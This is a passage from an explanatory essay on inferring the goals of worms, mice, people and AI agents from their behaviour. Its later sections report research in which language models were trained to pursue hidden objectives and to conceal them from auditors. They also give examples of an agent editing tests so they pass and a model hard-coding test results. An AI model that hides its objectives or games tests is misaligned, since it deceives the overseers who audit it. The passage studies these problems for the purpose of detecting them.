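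Starved worms kept the isothermal pattern but lost directed migration. Their fitted value was lower at 20°C than at the surrounding temperatures, and it depended on the temperature, not on whether the temperature was rising or falling. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that worms learn directed migration by associating a temperature with food, and that isothermal migration may be innate.

### Could something else have produced the same fit?

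Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the worms used dT by fitting a second model whose state was temperature alone. The two-variable model predicted held-out movements significantly better (p = 0.0002). This is good evidence that dT helps to predict where a worm goes next, but weaker evidence that worms value it. The temperature-only model has no information about which way the worm was heading, so some of the improvement may come from better predictions of drift. A better test would give both models the same drift and remove dT only from the value function.

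They also simulated 100 worms from the fitted values, starting at 15, 20 or 25°C, and most converged on 20°C, so the fit reproduces the main fact about fed worms. But the temperature-only fit also peaked around 20°C, and a worm could reach that temperature by several strategies, so the simulation does little to show which one worms use.

Another worry was that worms wandering at random might produce similar patterns by chance. Yamaguchi and colleagues shuffled the recorded temperature series to make 1,000 *surrogate data sets*, preserving how strongly each reading resembled the ones shortly before it, and ran the whole fitting procedure on each set. Both directed and isothermal migration were stronger in the real data than in the surrogates (p < 0.001 for each). This rules out aimless wandering, but worms following a quite different rule, such as fleeing warmth, could presumably produce the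 same result.

*Distribution and movement of Caenorhabditis* concludes that worms avoid warmth and have no drive towards the temperature where they were fed. On a steeper gradient, fed worms raised at 20°C spread fairly evenly between about 15 and 23°C. They moved up and down the gradient equally often within this range, and consistently moved towards the cold only when they started above it. As a general account, this conclusion is hard to reconcile with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that worms gathered at 20°C in all three of their gradients, but the difference in results suggests that the apparent goal depends on the conditions of the test.

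### The turns the model missed

A worm makes long, gently curving runs interrupted by sharp turns. Because runs supply far more data points than turns, the fit captured the gentle curves but not the sharp turns. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no relationship between the fitted values and how often worms turned sharply.

This gap is significant because worms may navigate largely by sharp turns. Luo, Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional thermotaxis in Caenorhabditis elegans is mediated by distinct sensorimotor strategies*, tracked hundreds of worms on a shallower gradient. Worms heading for a colder target made longer runs towards the cold and also used turns to point themselves that way, while worms heading for a warmer target relied only on the direction of their turns. Luo and colleagues found no steering during runs in either case, as worms crawling across the gradient veered towards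 the warm and cold sides about equally.

Other experiments do find a bias in how worms curve, but it need not involve choosing a direction. Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo (2021), in *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, simulated worms that crawled straighter while the temperature was rising and curved more while it was falling. Each curve went left or right at random. Combined with turns taken from real recordings, this rule reproduced both the migration towards warmth and the bias in curving. The directed migration in the fitted values could therefore come from a fairly crude rule.

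More recent worm research has mostly used other kinds of models. *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025) studies how worms navigate by smell and notes that models without internal states cannot explain why turns come in rapid bursts. If the same is true on a temperature gradient, T and dT do not fully describe even what matters to the worm, since two worms with the same sensations may be in different internal states.

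### Worms without AFD neurons

Yamaguchi and colleagues also applied their method to three strains of worm, each missing one pair of sensory neurons. Worms without the ASI or AWC neurons behaved normally, and their fitted values resembled those of ordinary fed worms. Worms without the AFD neurons drifted to the cold end. Their fitted value rose steadily as the temperature fell and no longer depended on dT. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe these worms as inefficiently aiming for lower temperatures.

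An earlier experiment suggests that removing AFD took away an ability the worms needed to pursue their old preference, rather than giving them a new one. In *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, Chung, Clark and colleagues (2006) put single worms in tiny droplets and repeatedly warmed and cooled them by one degree. The worms could not swim anywhere warmer or colder, so the experiment measured their response to temperature separately from where they ended up.

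Healthy worms raised at 20°C changed direction more often as the droplet warmed and less often as it cooled, when the droplet was above 20°C. On a plate, this response would carry them towards the cold. Below 20°C, the response was weak or absent. Chung and colleagues then used a laser to cut the fibres through which both AFD neurons sense temperature. After this, the worms had the same weak response above and below 20°C.

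Healthy worms already had a cold-seeking response, which they used when they were too warm. Surgery had therefore not created a drive towards the cold, but the operated worms seemed unable to switch the response on and off according to the temperature. If they had acquired a preference for cold, the response should have become stronger, but above 20°C it became weaker. Chung and colleagues warn more generally that animals can gather at one end of a gradient without having any neural pathway for seeking that end.

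This seems to contradict the fit, in which worms without AFD responded to temperature itself and not to its rate of change, but the mathematics removes much of the conflict. If the value falls by k for every degree of warming, then v = −kT. Multiplying the passive dynamics above by exp v then lowers the expected next temperature by k times the variance of the temperature noise. If k is 2 and the variance is 0.01, the shift is 0.02 degrees per step, whether the worm is at 15°C or 23°C. A worm could behave like this without sensing how warm it was. A linear value function therefore describes the same behaviour as a constant shift towards the cold, even though it looks like a preference among temperatures.

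Worms may also stay in the cold because they are unable to move away. *Distribution and movement of Caenorhabditis* reports that worms placed beyond the cold edge of their usual range soon stopped moving. Yamaguchi and colleagues' drift model has no term for this, so a worm that was only sluggish could appear to value its location. Fruit flies raise the same concern. *Pervasive Effects of Wolbachia on Host Temperature Preference*, a study of how a common bacterium affects flies, excluded flies that had clustered at the cold end from its main analysis because they had probably become too cold to move.

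Losing the AFD neurons also doesn't always send worms to the cold. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, removing the neurons disrupted movement in both directions. They note that earlier studies found either cold-seeking or no preference. A weakened response that sometimes survives would explain this variation better than a new goal would.

### How independent was the check?

Yamaguchi and colleagues included dT in the state because AFD was known to encode it. They relied on the same knowledge when they took the loss of the dT pattern in worms without AFD as support for their interpretation.

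The check still provided some evidence, because it could have failed. The fit could have given dT no role even though it was in the state, and the pattern could have survived the loss of AFD or disappeared with the loss of AWC, which also senses changes in temperature. The result links AFD to the pattern but cannot show that AFD contributes dT. As Ikeda and colleagues point out, AFD also encodes absolute temperature, so removing it takes away both of the model's variables. AFD also has functions unrelated to temperature. *AFD thermosensory neurons mediate tactile-dependent locomotion modulation in C. elegans* links it to how worms adjust their crawling after touch.

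The normal behaviour of fed worms without AWC was misleading in a different way, because AWC matters a great deal once a worm is hungry. In *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity*, Takeishi, Yeon and colleagues (2020) found that after three hours without food, worms largely stopped moving towards their familiar temperature, although AFD still responded to temperature much as before. When the researchers silenced AWC during the test, the starved worms headed for the familiar temperature again.

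Starved worms and worms without AFD therefore need different explanations, even though both lose directed migration in the fit. The starved worms could still sense temperature and navigate by it, but signals from AWC overrode that behaviour. An hour of feeding restored it, while the smell of bacteria alone did not. The effect of starvation is therefore closer to a change of motive. It probably did not make the worms actively avoid 20°C, though the fitted values suggest it did. Takeishi and colleagues' starved worms moved almost at random with respect to the gradient, and *Distribution and movement of Caenorhabditis* also found no active avoidance of the temperature at which worms had starved.

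Motive and sensation are hard to separate even in worms. Thapliyal, Gopinath and Glauser (2026), in *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons*, found that worms almost stopped backing away from heat after six hours without food, and that starvation had changed how the AWC neurons responded to heat. Hunger can apparently change a worm's behaviour partly by changing what it senses.

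### Describing an AI agent's situation

An analyst of an AI agent must also choose what to include in the state. Suppose a coding agent leaves a bug unfixed in a file it never opened. The agent appears not to care about the bug if the state includes the whole code base, but if the state includes only what the agent has read, the analyst can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it cares.

Developers have an advantage over worm researchers because they can record exactly what information enters the agent. They still have to find out which of that information the agent uses, since it can track something without reliably acting on it, as the maze-solving network did with the cheese.

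If an agent ends up somewhere different after researchers disable part of its network or retrain it, they can't conclude from that alone that it has a new goal. Like the worms without AFD, it may have lost information or a skill that it needed for the old one. A language model that fails at a task may likewise lack the information or skill rather than the goal. Chung and colleagues' droplet experiment suggests a better test, in which researchers change one input under controlled conditions and measure how the agent's next action shifts. With software, they can also restore the disabled part and see whether the original behaviour returns.

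## Mice in a labyrinth: several reward models for the same animals

Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted a single reward function to an hour of a worm's crawling. That approach fails for a thirsty mouse that walks to a water port, drinks and goes home, because the mouse crosses the same junctions in opposite directions within seconds. Several research groups have therefore built models in which an animal's rewards change over time and tested them on the same recordings of mice in a labyrinth. Because the mice are the same, any difference in the goals these groups found comes from their choice of data and model.

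### A night in the maze

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, built a maze of dark tunnels with six levels of branching. It had 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, for a total of 127 positions, and a short tunnel connected it to the mouse's cage. Twenty mice each had free access to the maze for seven hours, one at a time, and nobody trained or handled them.

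Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day. They had food in the cage, but their only water was at one of the maze's dead ends. A port there gave a drop when a mouse poked it, then nothing for 90 seconds. The other ten had food and water in the cage and got none in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, so the researchers left it out.

The thirsty mice learned the route to the port, which takes six correct choices in a row, after about ten drinks. Late in the night, about three quarters of their walks from the entrance to the port had no wrong turns, and the fastest took two seconds. Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the mice were following scent marks by rotating the maze 180 degrees for four experienced animals. Three went to the port before visiting the spot where scent marks would have led them. Location is therefore a reasonable choice of state for the mice,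 though it was not for the worms.

Rosenberg and colleagues divided the mice's time in the maze into walking straight to the water port, walking straight to the exit, and exploring, which covered everything else. Thirsty mice spent 84 per cent of their time exploring, and the others spent 95 per cent. Even after a drink, thirsty mice usually wandered off into the maze.

### Exploring by turning rules

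Rosenberg and colleagues described most of this exploration without a reward function. They counted which way the mice left each junction, depending on how the mice had entered it. The mice tended to keep going rather than turn back and to alternate left and right turns, and they had a mild preference for turning off a straight corridor. Four probabilities summarize these habits, and their values were almost identical in all 19 mice, thirsty or not.

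The researchers then simulated a walker that used a mouse's four probabilities and remembered only its last move. They counted how many visits to dead ends it made before it had reached half of them. By this measure, the walker was 87 per cent as efficient as a real mouse, while a walker that turned at random was 60 per cent as efficient. The first walker also reproduced a pattern that had puzzled the researchers. Real mice visited the dead ends around the edge of the maze 2.2 times as often as those in the middle, and the walker did so 1.97 times as often, although it was not programmed to favour any place.

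Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how well the next move could be predicted. A random guess among three exits leaves 1.585 bits of uncertainty (a perfect prediction would leave zero). Their best model, based on counts of what a mouse did after each recent sequence of positions, left 1.24 bits. A model using only the four turning probabilities left about 18 per cent more. Neither model assumes that the mouse has a goal, so their scores serve as a baseline for reward models.

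### Goals with changing weights

A perfect trip to the water port and back shows why a fixed reward fails. The mouse passes six junctions on the way in and the same six on the way out. If its policy depends only on its position, the best policy sends it inwards half the time at each junction. A simulated mouse with that policy would reach the water without a wrong turn on one trip in 64.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change during the trip:

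r_t(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a *goal map*, which assigns a number to every position in the maze. Its weight at time t is αₖ,ₜ. Suppose one map has a 1 at the port, another has a 1 at home, and both have 0 everywhere else. If their weights are 5 and 1, the port is worth 5 and home is worth 1. If the weights later swap, so do the rewards. The model favours weights that change only a little from one second to the next. At each moment, the modelled mouse chooses soft-optimally, as though its current rewards would last.

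All the trips in a group share the same weights at each step from the start of the trip, so the method needs trips that follow a similar course. Ashwood and colleagues wrote each trip as a string of characters, one for each position, and clustered trips whose strings differed by only a few edits. They kept the largest cluster for each group of mice. This left 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the others, although every mouse had made more than 100 trips. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of these trips and used the rest to measure held-out likelihood.

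For the thirsty mice, the held-out likelihood levelled off at two reward maps. One had a large reward at the water port and the other had a large reward at home. After about six seconds, home became more rewarding than the port. A third map only repeated the water map. Two maps were also best for the mice with free water. One was again a home map. Ashwood and colleagues call the other "explore", and its rewards were spread over much of the maze, with a very low value at home and a very high value at a position close to home.

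Both sets of maps predicted held-out trips much better than fixed rewards did. Of 200 trips simulated from the thirsty mice's changing rewards, 191 reached the water in the time available, while none of the trips simulated from two fixed-reward models did.

In the real data, 199 of the 200 selected trips reached the water in that time. Yet in the full recordings, thirsty mice began about half their trips by exploring. The selection had removed nearly all the exploring from the thirsty group, so the absence of an "explore" map there is weak evidence about thirsty mice in general. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* raises a similar concern, that such curation would introduce bias and distort the natural statistics of the behaviour.

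The home map also partly reflects how the researchers prepared the data. They defined every trip as ending at home, and they padded the shorter trips with extra time there.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the growing attraction of home to satiation and fatigue. Fatigue seems unlikely after six seconds. A simpler possibility is that the port had just dispensed water and would stay empty for a minute and a half, so a mouse could leave even if it wanted water as much as before. The model's state includes the mouse's position but not whether the port is empty, so the model would represent the port becoming empty as a change in what the mouse wants.

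### Goals that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* replaces the drifting weights with sudden switches. At each step, the modelled mouse has one of K intentions, and each intention has its own reward function. The chance of changing from intention i to intention j depends only on i:

P(zₜ = j | zₜ₋₁ = i) = Λᵢⱼ

Here zₜ is the intention at time t, and Λ is a table of switching probabilities. Nobody can observe the intentions, so the computer starts with a guess at the reward functions. It then calculates how probable each intention was at each step, refits each reward function to the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats both stages until the fit stops improving.

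Zhu and colleagues, who developed the method, applied it to the same 200 and 207 trips. They settled on two intentions for each group, which they called "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice and "exploring" and "tired" for the others. The method had a higher held-out likelihood than dynamic IRL, and they concluded that a mouse's motives probably change in steps rather than smoothly.

This conclusion may be right, but the two methods differ in several ways. Dynamic IRL gives each position one reward, while the newer method can reward each action at each position separately, which lets it match the mice's choices more closely. The newer method also uses a slightly different model of choice, the Boltzmann-rational model. In a simulated test, it beat dynamic IRL even when each method had only one intention, so at least some of its advantage doesn't come from switching between intentions.

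Zhu and colleagues' method still did better on a score that penalises extra parameters. But they ran each fit from ten starting points and kept the one with the best likelihood on the held-out trips. Because they used those trips to choose the model, its likelihood on them was probably somewhat too high.

Dynamic IRL is poorly suited to measuring how abruptly a mouse switches goals, because its weights are shared across trips. If every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, but after five seconds on some trips and eight on others, the shared weights would still change gradually.

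The sizes of the rewards are harder to compare than their locations. Dynamic IRL fitted the thirsty mice's behaviour best with a discount factor of 0.7, while Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.99 for the same trips. A reward six steps away keeps 12 per cent of its value at 0.7 and 94 per cent at 0.99. Potential shaping adds further uncertainty when rewards depend on actions.

The names of the intentions also imply more than the fit shows. "Tired" describes a policy of going to the entrance and staying there, but the thirsty mice had their food in the cage, so they could have gone there to eat. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that mice were most likely to enter the maze just after returning to the cage, and that the rate of entry fell to a quarter over the next minute. One would expect the reverse if the mice had gone home because they were tired.

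### Whole nights instead of selected trips

Later studies used much more of the recordings. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used a switching model, but fitted it to each of the ten thirsty mice separately. They excluded the first 20 minutes, when the mice were still learning the maze, and kept an average of 15,000 steps per mouse. Their model favours similar rewards for neighbouring positions.

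The held-out likelihood typically levelled off at three maps. Every mouse had a water map, but followed it less than half the time and explored the rest of the time. Once the data included this exploration, the thirsty mice had "explore" maps too. Some had two, with distinct patterns of exploration, while others had one main exploration map and occasionally used a third map.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, introduced a method called SWIRL. They cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps instead of selecting similar trips. SWIRL calls the intentions *hidden modes* and adds two kinds of dependence on the past:

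P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ) and r_z(sₜ₋₁, sₜ)

The first expression lets the chance of switching modes depend on the mouse's position, so a mouse at the port can be especially likely to switch. The second lets the reward in each mode depend on the mouse's previous position as well as its current one. Arriving at the port can then be rewarding while staying there is not, which suits a port that gives one drop at a time.

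Ke and colleagues first ran a recovery test in a small simulated grid, where the agent could get water only once per visit. Only the full model recovered the true rewards accurately. Versions in which switching did not depend on location were worse at detecting when the agent changed modes. The test shows that leaving out the past can distort the inferred rewards, although the simulated agent, like the simulated worms, followed the model's assumptions.

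In the labyrinth, SWIRL found three modes: seeking water, going home and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than versions without the dependence on history. Longer histories raised the likelihood further, but the modes stayed almost the same.

The turning rules suggest one reason why longer histories help. For example, a mouse might never turn back at a three-way junction and choose the other two exits equally often. If it enters equally often from each side, it also leaves equally often by each exit. A model that uses only the mouse's current position would therefore give all three exits equal probability, with 1.585 bits of uncertainty per choice. Including the mouse's previous position reduces the uncertainty to 1 bit.

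Recognising a reversal takes three positions: the left arm, the junction, and the left arm again, so a reward that depends on only two positions cannot penalise it. Part of the gain from longer histories may therefore come from capturing how mice turn, which would explain why longer histories barely affected the modes.

Longer histories soon become impractical, because two positions already give 127 × 127 = 16,129 combinations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) instead lets switching depend on accumulated experience, such as growing satiation. It finds the same three modes and assigns a higher likelihood to held-out data.

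### How many goals do the mice have?

| Study | Data | Goals found |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 200 and 207 similar trips | Thirsty mice: water, home. Others: explore, home |
| *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* | The same trips | Thirsty mice: "thirsty", "tired". Others: "exploring", "tired" |
| Jha and colleagues (2024) | Most of the night, each thirsty mouse separately | Water, and one or two main patterns of exploring |
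| Ke and colleagues | 238 stretches of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |

Every model of the thirsty mice includes water-seeking, so that result does not depend on a particular method. It is also the least surprising result, since the experimenters made the mice thirsty and put water in the labyrinth. Whether a model also includes an "explore" goal for thirsty mice depends mainly on whether the analyst kept the trips on which they explored. The studies that found three goals only partly agree on what they are. Besides water-seeking, Jha and colleagues describe two kinds of exploring, while SWIRL has exploring and going home.

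Held-out likelihood also leaves the number of intentions to the analyst's judgement, because it often rises quickly and then flattens as intentions are added. Zhu and colleagues regard the number as a way for researchers to choose how finely to divide behaviour. In a second experiment, mice chose between two water spouts, and two and three intentions were both reasonable according to the score that penalises extra parameters. The researchers picked three because it made more biological sense.

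The likelihoods reported in different papers also can't be compared directly. Ashwood and colleagues predicted what a mouse did each second, including when it stayed put. Rosenberg and colleagues predicted only the choices mice made at junctions while exploring, and left out direct walks because they are easy to predict. A fair comparison has to score every model on the same steps, and should include the turning rules. Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared their models with random choice and other reward models, which is an easier standard.

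### Is exploring a goal?

In the original study, "exploring" meant any time in the maze not spent walking directly to the water or the exit. A category defined by what it excludes could contain several motives, or none. A hidden mode has a similar weakness, because fitting a model with a spare mode assigns to that mode whatever behaviour the others predict badly.

The "explore" map from dynamic IRL assigns rewards to particular positions, which implies that mice value those positions. But the simulated walker valued no position and still visited the edge of the maze almost twice as often as the middle. A model that explains behaviour only by rewards for places would have to assign extra reward to the edge to account for those visits.

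Researchers could check this by simulating a night of walking from the four turning probabilities and fitting the reward models to it. If the fit produced an "explore" map, similar maps from real mice would be weak evidence of a goal. Researchers could also rearrange the tunnels. Mice that valued certain places should then find new routes to them, while mice that followed turning rules would end up wherever those rules led in the new layout.

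There is better evidence that mice want to be in the maze. Mice with free water spent 44 per cent of the night there, though it offered them nothing to eat or drink. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling is rewarding in itself. They doubt that it works like hunger, because exploring would then make a mouse less eager to go back, and mice that had just explored were more eager. They suggest keeping mice out of the maze for some hours to see whether the animals explore more afterwards.

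Most plausibly, exploring is one of the mouse's goals when it chooses between the cage and the maze, but turning rules largely determine its route once it is inside. A goal map combines the goal and the rules, so it is misleading about how the mouse gets around.

"Exploration" had a more definite meaning in the experiment with two spouts. Only one spout gave water, and the researchers moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was doing well. In the mode Zhu and colleagues call "exploration", mice tended to pick the opposite side from their last choice, whether or not that choice had been rewarded. This mode appeared mostly just after the water moved, when trying the other side was useful. This definition is specific enough about the next choice that data could contradict it. But it also describes a pattern of action, and the mouse's reason could be curiosity or a wish to find the water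 again.

### From predicting steps to generating behaviour

Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, extend this work to objectives that switch or change gradually with experience. They found that mice catching crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a hunt. For mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they estimated how the rewards changed as the mice learned. The models predicted held-out actions in both experiments and generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance.

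Generating behaviour is a different test from predicting it. For each held-out prediction, the model starts from where the animal really was, so one mistake does not affect the next prediction. A simulated animal continues from its own last move, so small errors can add up and keep it from reaching the water or the cricket. Models with similar likelihoods may therefore generate quite different behaviour.

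Passing this test does not prove that the fitted goals are real, because the walker with four turning probabilities produced fairly realistic exploration without having any goals.

Learning also makes rewards harder to infer, because a mouse's knowledge changes while its goals may be changing too. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a mouse that suddenly began drinking five times as often after 23 minutes in the maze. More than 11 minutes later, it suddenly began taking long, direct routes to the port from distant parts of the maze. It had presumably wanted water all along and had now worked out the layout. A model fitted on the assumption that the mouse had always known the layout could wrongly show a jump in the reward for water. Estimates of how rewards change during learning therefore depend on how accurately the model represents what the animal knows at each stage.

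### AI agents whose objective may shift

An AI agent's objective may also seem to change within a task. Suppose a coding agent spends an hour trying to repair a program and then starts editing the tests so that they pass. A single reward function fitted to the whole run would average the two phases and describe neither well. A switching model could show when the change happened.

The agent may have had the same goal before and after the switch, wanting the tests to pass all along and editing them only after its honest attempts failed, much as a mouse may leave an empty port while still wanting water. An analyst can check this by adding the number of failed attempts to the state and seeing whether the second mode is still needed. Developers, unlike mouse researchers, can also restart the agent just before the switch with the record of failures removed, to see whether it still edits the tests.

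The choice of runs matters as much as it did for the mice. If developers analyse only runs that look alike, or only those that finished the task, they may discard the behaviour they want to explain. They should set aside whole runs for the final comparison, choose the number of modes and other settings on separate runs, and include a model without goals, such as one that predicts each action from the last few. If several reward models outperform it and yield the same objective, as the mouse models did with water, developers can be more confident in that objective than in one that appears only with a particular number of modes.

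## Cursor balancing and planted objectives: testing the method where the goal is known

Nobody knows whether a mouse has the goal that an "explore" map describes, so researchers can't check whether the fit is correct. Recovery tests have a known answer, but their simulated animals are built to follow the assumed model. A harder test uses real subjects whose goals are known. Researchers can give people a goal by instructing them, and can give a language model one by training it.

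### Two ways to balance a cursor

Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, chose a task in which success reveals little about the goal. The subject moves one hand from side to side to keep a cursor on a screen for six seconds. The cursor runs away from the centre unless the hand counteracts it:

ẋ = λ(x + p)

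Here x is the cursor's position, ẋ is its velocity, p is the hand's position, and λ sets the difficulty. Positions to the right of the centre are positive. Suppose λ is 3 and the cursor is 1 cm to the right. If the hand stays at the centre, the cursor moves right at 3 cm per second and speeds up. It reaches the edge of the screen, 10 cm from the centre, in less than 0.8 seconds. If the hand is 1 cm to the left, the cursor stays where it is. If the hand is 2 cm to the left, the cursor moves back towards the centre at 3 cm per second.

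A player can therefore succeed by bringing the cursor back to the centre or by stopping it wherever it is. Sadeghi and colleagues call these objectives *position control* and *velocity control*.

They recruited 18 students and divided them into three groups of six. They told one group to keep the cursor at the centre at all times, another to keep it still anywhere on the screen, and the third only to do their best not to fail. The task became harder in small steps until people failed almost every time. Two rhesus monkeys had already done the same task in an earlier study, earning a reward for each success.

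### What each objective predicts

Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a player with a hand weighing 1 kg, a slow and noisy muscle, and a delay of 50 milliseconds in what it sees. The simulated player chooses the movements that minimise a total cost:

J = Σₜ (q xₜ² + v ẋₜ² + 10 uₜ²)

The command to the muscle is u, so the last term penalises effort. Position control has a large q and zero v, and velocity control has the reverse. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so these are two candidate reward functions. The researchers chose these two extremes by hand and worked out how behaviour would differ between them, whereas IRL would estimate q and v from the data.

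Success rates were similar under both objectives, so they did not distinguish them. But under position control, the hand lagged further behind the cursor and moved further relative to it, since returning the cursor to the centre takes a larger movement than stopping it. Under velocity control, the cursor tended to drift slowly to one side and stay there.

The most useful signature was the relationship between the cursor's typical distance from the centre and its typical speed in each trial. Position control kept the distance small but allowed high speeds, and velocity control did the reverse. Changing the noise, the delay or the penalty on effort in the simulation did not produce the same differences. If it had, an error in any of these settings could have been mistaken for a difference in goals.

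The instructed groups differed as the model predicted. People told to keep the cursor at the centre had longer lags (p = 0.004) and moved their hands more relative to the cursor's movement (p < 0.001). The two groups also differed in the comparison of distance with speed (p < 0.001).

### From instructed people to monkeys

Sadeghi and colleagues then trained a classifier on 2,250 simulated trials of each objective. It uses the cursor's typical distance and speed in a trial to estimate the probability that the player was using position control. On new simulated trials, it misclassified 6.2 per cent of position-control trials and 5.5 per cent of velocity-control trials.

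The classifier had not been trained on human data, but it correctly identified the objective of all 12 instructed people when the researchers averaged its estimates over each person's trials. This is much better evidence than a recovery test, but the sample is small. A method that misjudged one person in five would still get all 12 right about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers had also already checked that the signature separated these same two groups, so the test was not entirely independent.

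Sadeghi and colleagues then applied the classifier to subjects whose objectives were unknown. Some of the uninstructed people appeared to use mainly position control and others mainly velocity control. Monkey I seemed to prefer velocity control, and Monkey J position control. The researchers labelled many individual trials "uncertain" because the probability of position control was between 5 and 95 per cent.

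The conclusion about the monkeys is weaker than the one about the instructed students. The students tried to follow a clear instruction, so they probably came close to the two extremes in the simulation. The monkeys worked out their own way of earning a reward, and nothing required it to resemble either extreme. Unlike in the simulations and most subjects, Monkey J's hand movements did not shrink relative to the cursor's as the task became harder. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to variation between individuals, which they also saw in people. It could equally mean that neither objective describes Monkey J well.

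The classifier also has only two labels, so it cannot identify a third objective. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that position and velocity are the quantities most directly related to the task and are easier to sense than quantities such as acceleration. But the monkeys' reward depended only on whether the cursor stayed on the screen. A monkey that cared only about the reward could ignore the cursor in the middle of the screen and act only when it approached an edge. Its cursor would often drift, and the classifier might well label that velocity control. The test on instructed people cannot rule this out, because nobody was told to play that way.

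One remedy would be to instruct another group of people to avoid the edges and see how the classifier labels them. Another would be to start the cursor away from the centre. A player using position control should bring it back to the centre, one using velocity control should stop it where it is, and one avoiding the edges should let it drift until it nears an edge. In simulations by Sadeghi and colleagues, random starting positions separated position control from velocity control more clearly. They left the experiment for later, and they do not claim that their model is the "ground truth" about what the subjects were doing.

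### Planting an objective in a language model

Researchers can train an objective into a language model, not just instruct it to pursue one. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers trained a chatbot to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not this helped the user. A *reward model* is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges.

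*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an objective was planted in a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including one towards chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. If the model also acts on the other five, which it has only read about, it has learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

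Marks and colleagues then ran a blind audit, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features that people can try to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes on this model relied crucially on access to its training data. That access gives an auditor a big advantage, because the data included documents that came close to stating the objective.

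People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents that chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. A single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic warns that it also used this game while developing the agents, so the results may not carry over to other models.

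Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. With it, agents could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. The text sometimes included false details, but themes that recurred in several places were more likely to be true.

The same experiments showed how easily the training data can reveal a planted objective. Agents that could search only the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to be in the later stages and searched mainly there.

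An agent won if its report established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. This is a demanding standard, but a model can know about a bias without wanting to exploit it. An auditor might write much the same report about a model that had read the invented study and separately picked up 47 odd habits. The audit therefore tests whether investigators can find what was planted, but not how far the planted material works as a goal inside the model.

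### Auditing 56 models

Any one model could be unusually easy or hard to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours resemble goals, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or a wish for users to become emotionally attached. Others are closer to habits, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

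For each behaviour, the researchers made four models. They trained two on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour and two on thousands of conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all four not to confess to the behaviour, using a weaker method on one model in each pair and a stronger method on the other. Anthropic reports that without this second round of training, the models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts. After the stronger training, the rate was below 2 per cent.

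An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format.

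The success rates behind these averages varied widely between models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, perhaps because continuing a text is so similar to how those models learned their behaviour. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training, the agent succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

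Tools for inspecting the models' internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training. The agent did not always reach the right hypothesis even when it had good evidence. One model cheated by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool revealed features in that model related to the format of programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the agent had summaries that described a model's growing enthusiasm, but mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

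The success rates depend on the investigator as well as the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. The scoring is also fairly generous about what counts as finding a goal. An agent that correctly reports that a model steers conversations towards emotional connection describes its behaviour without establishing whether the model wants attachment, or wants approval and has learned that emotional conversations earn it.

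### Recovering the training reward from a model's answers

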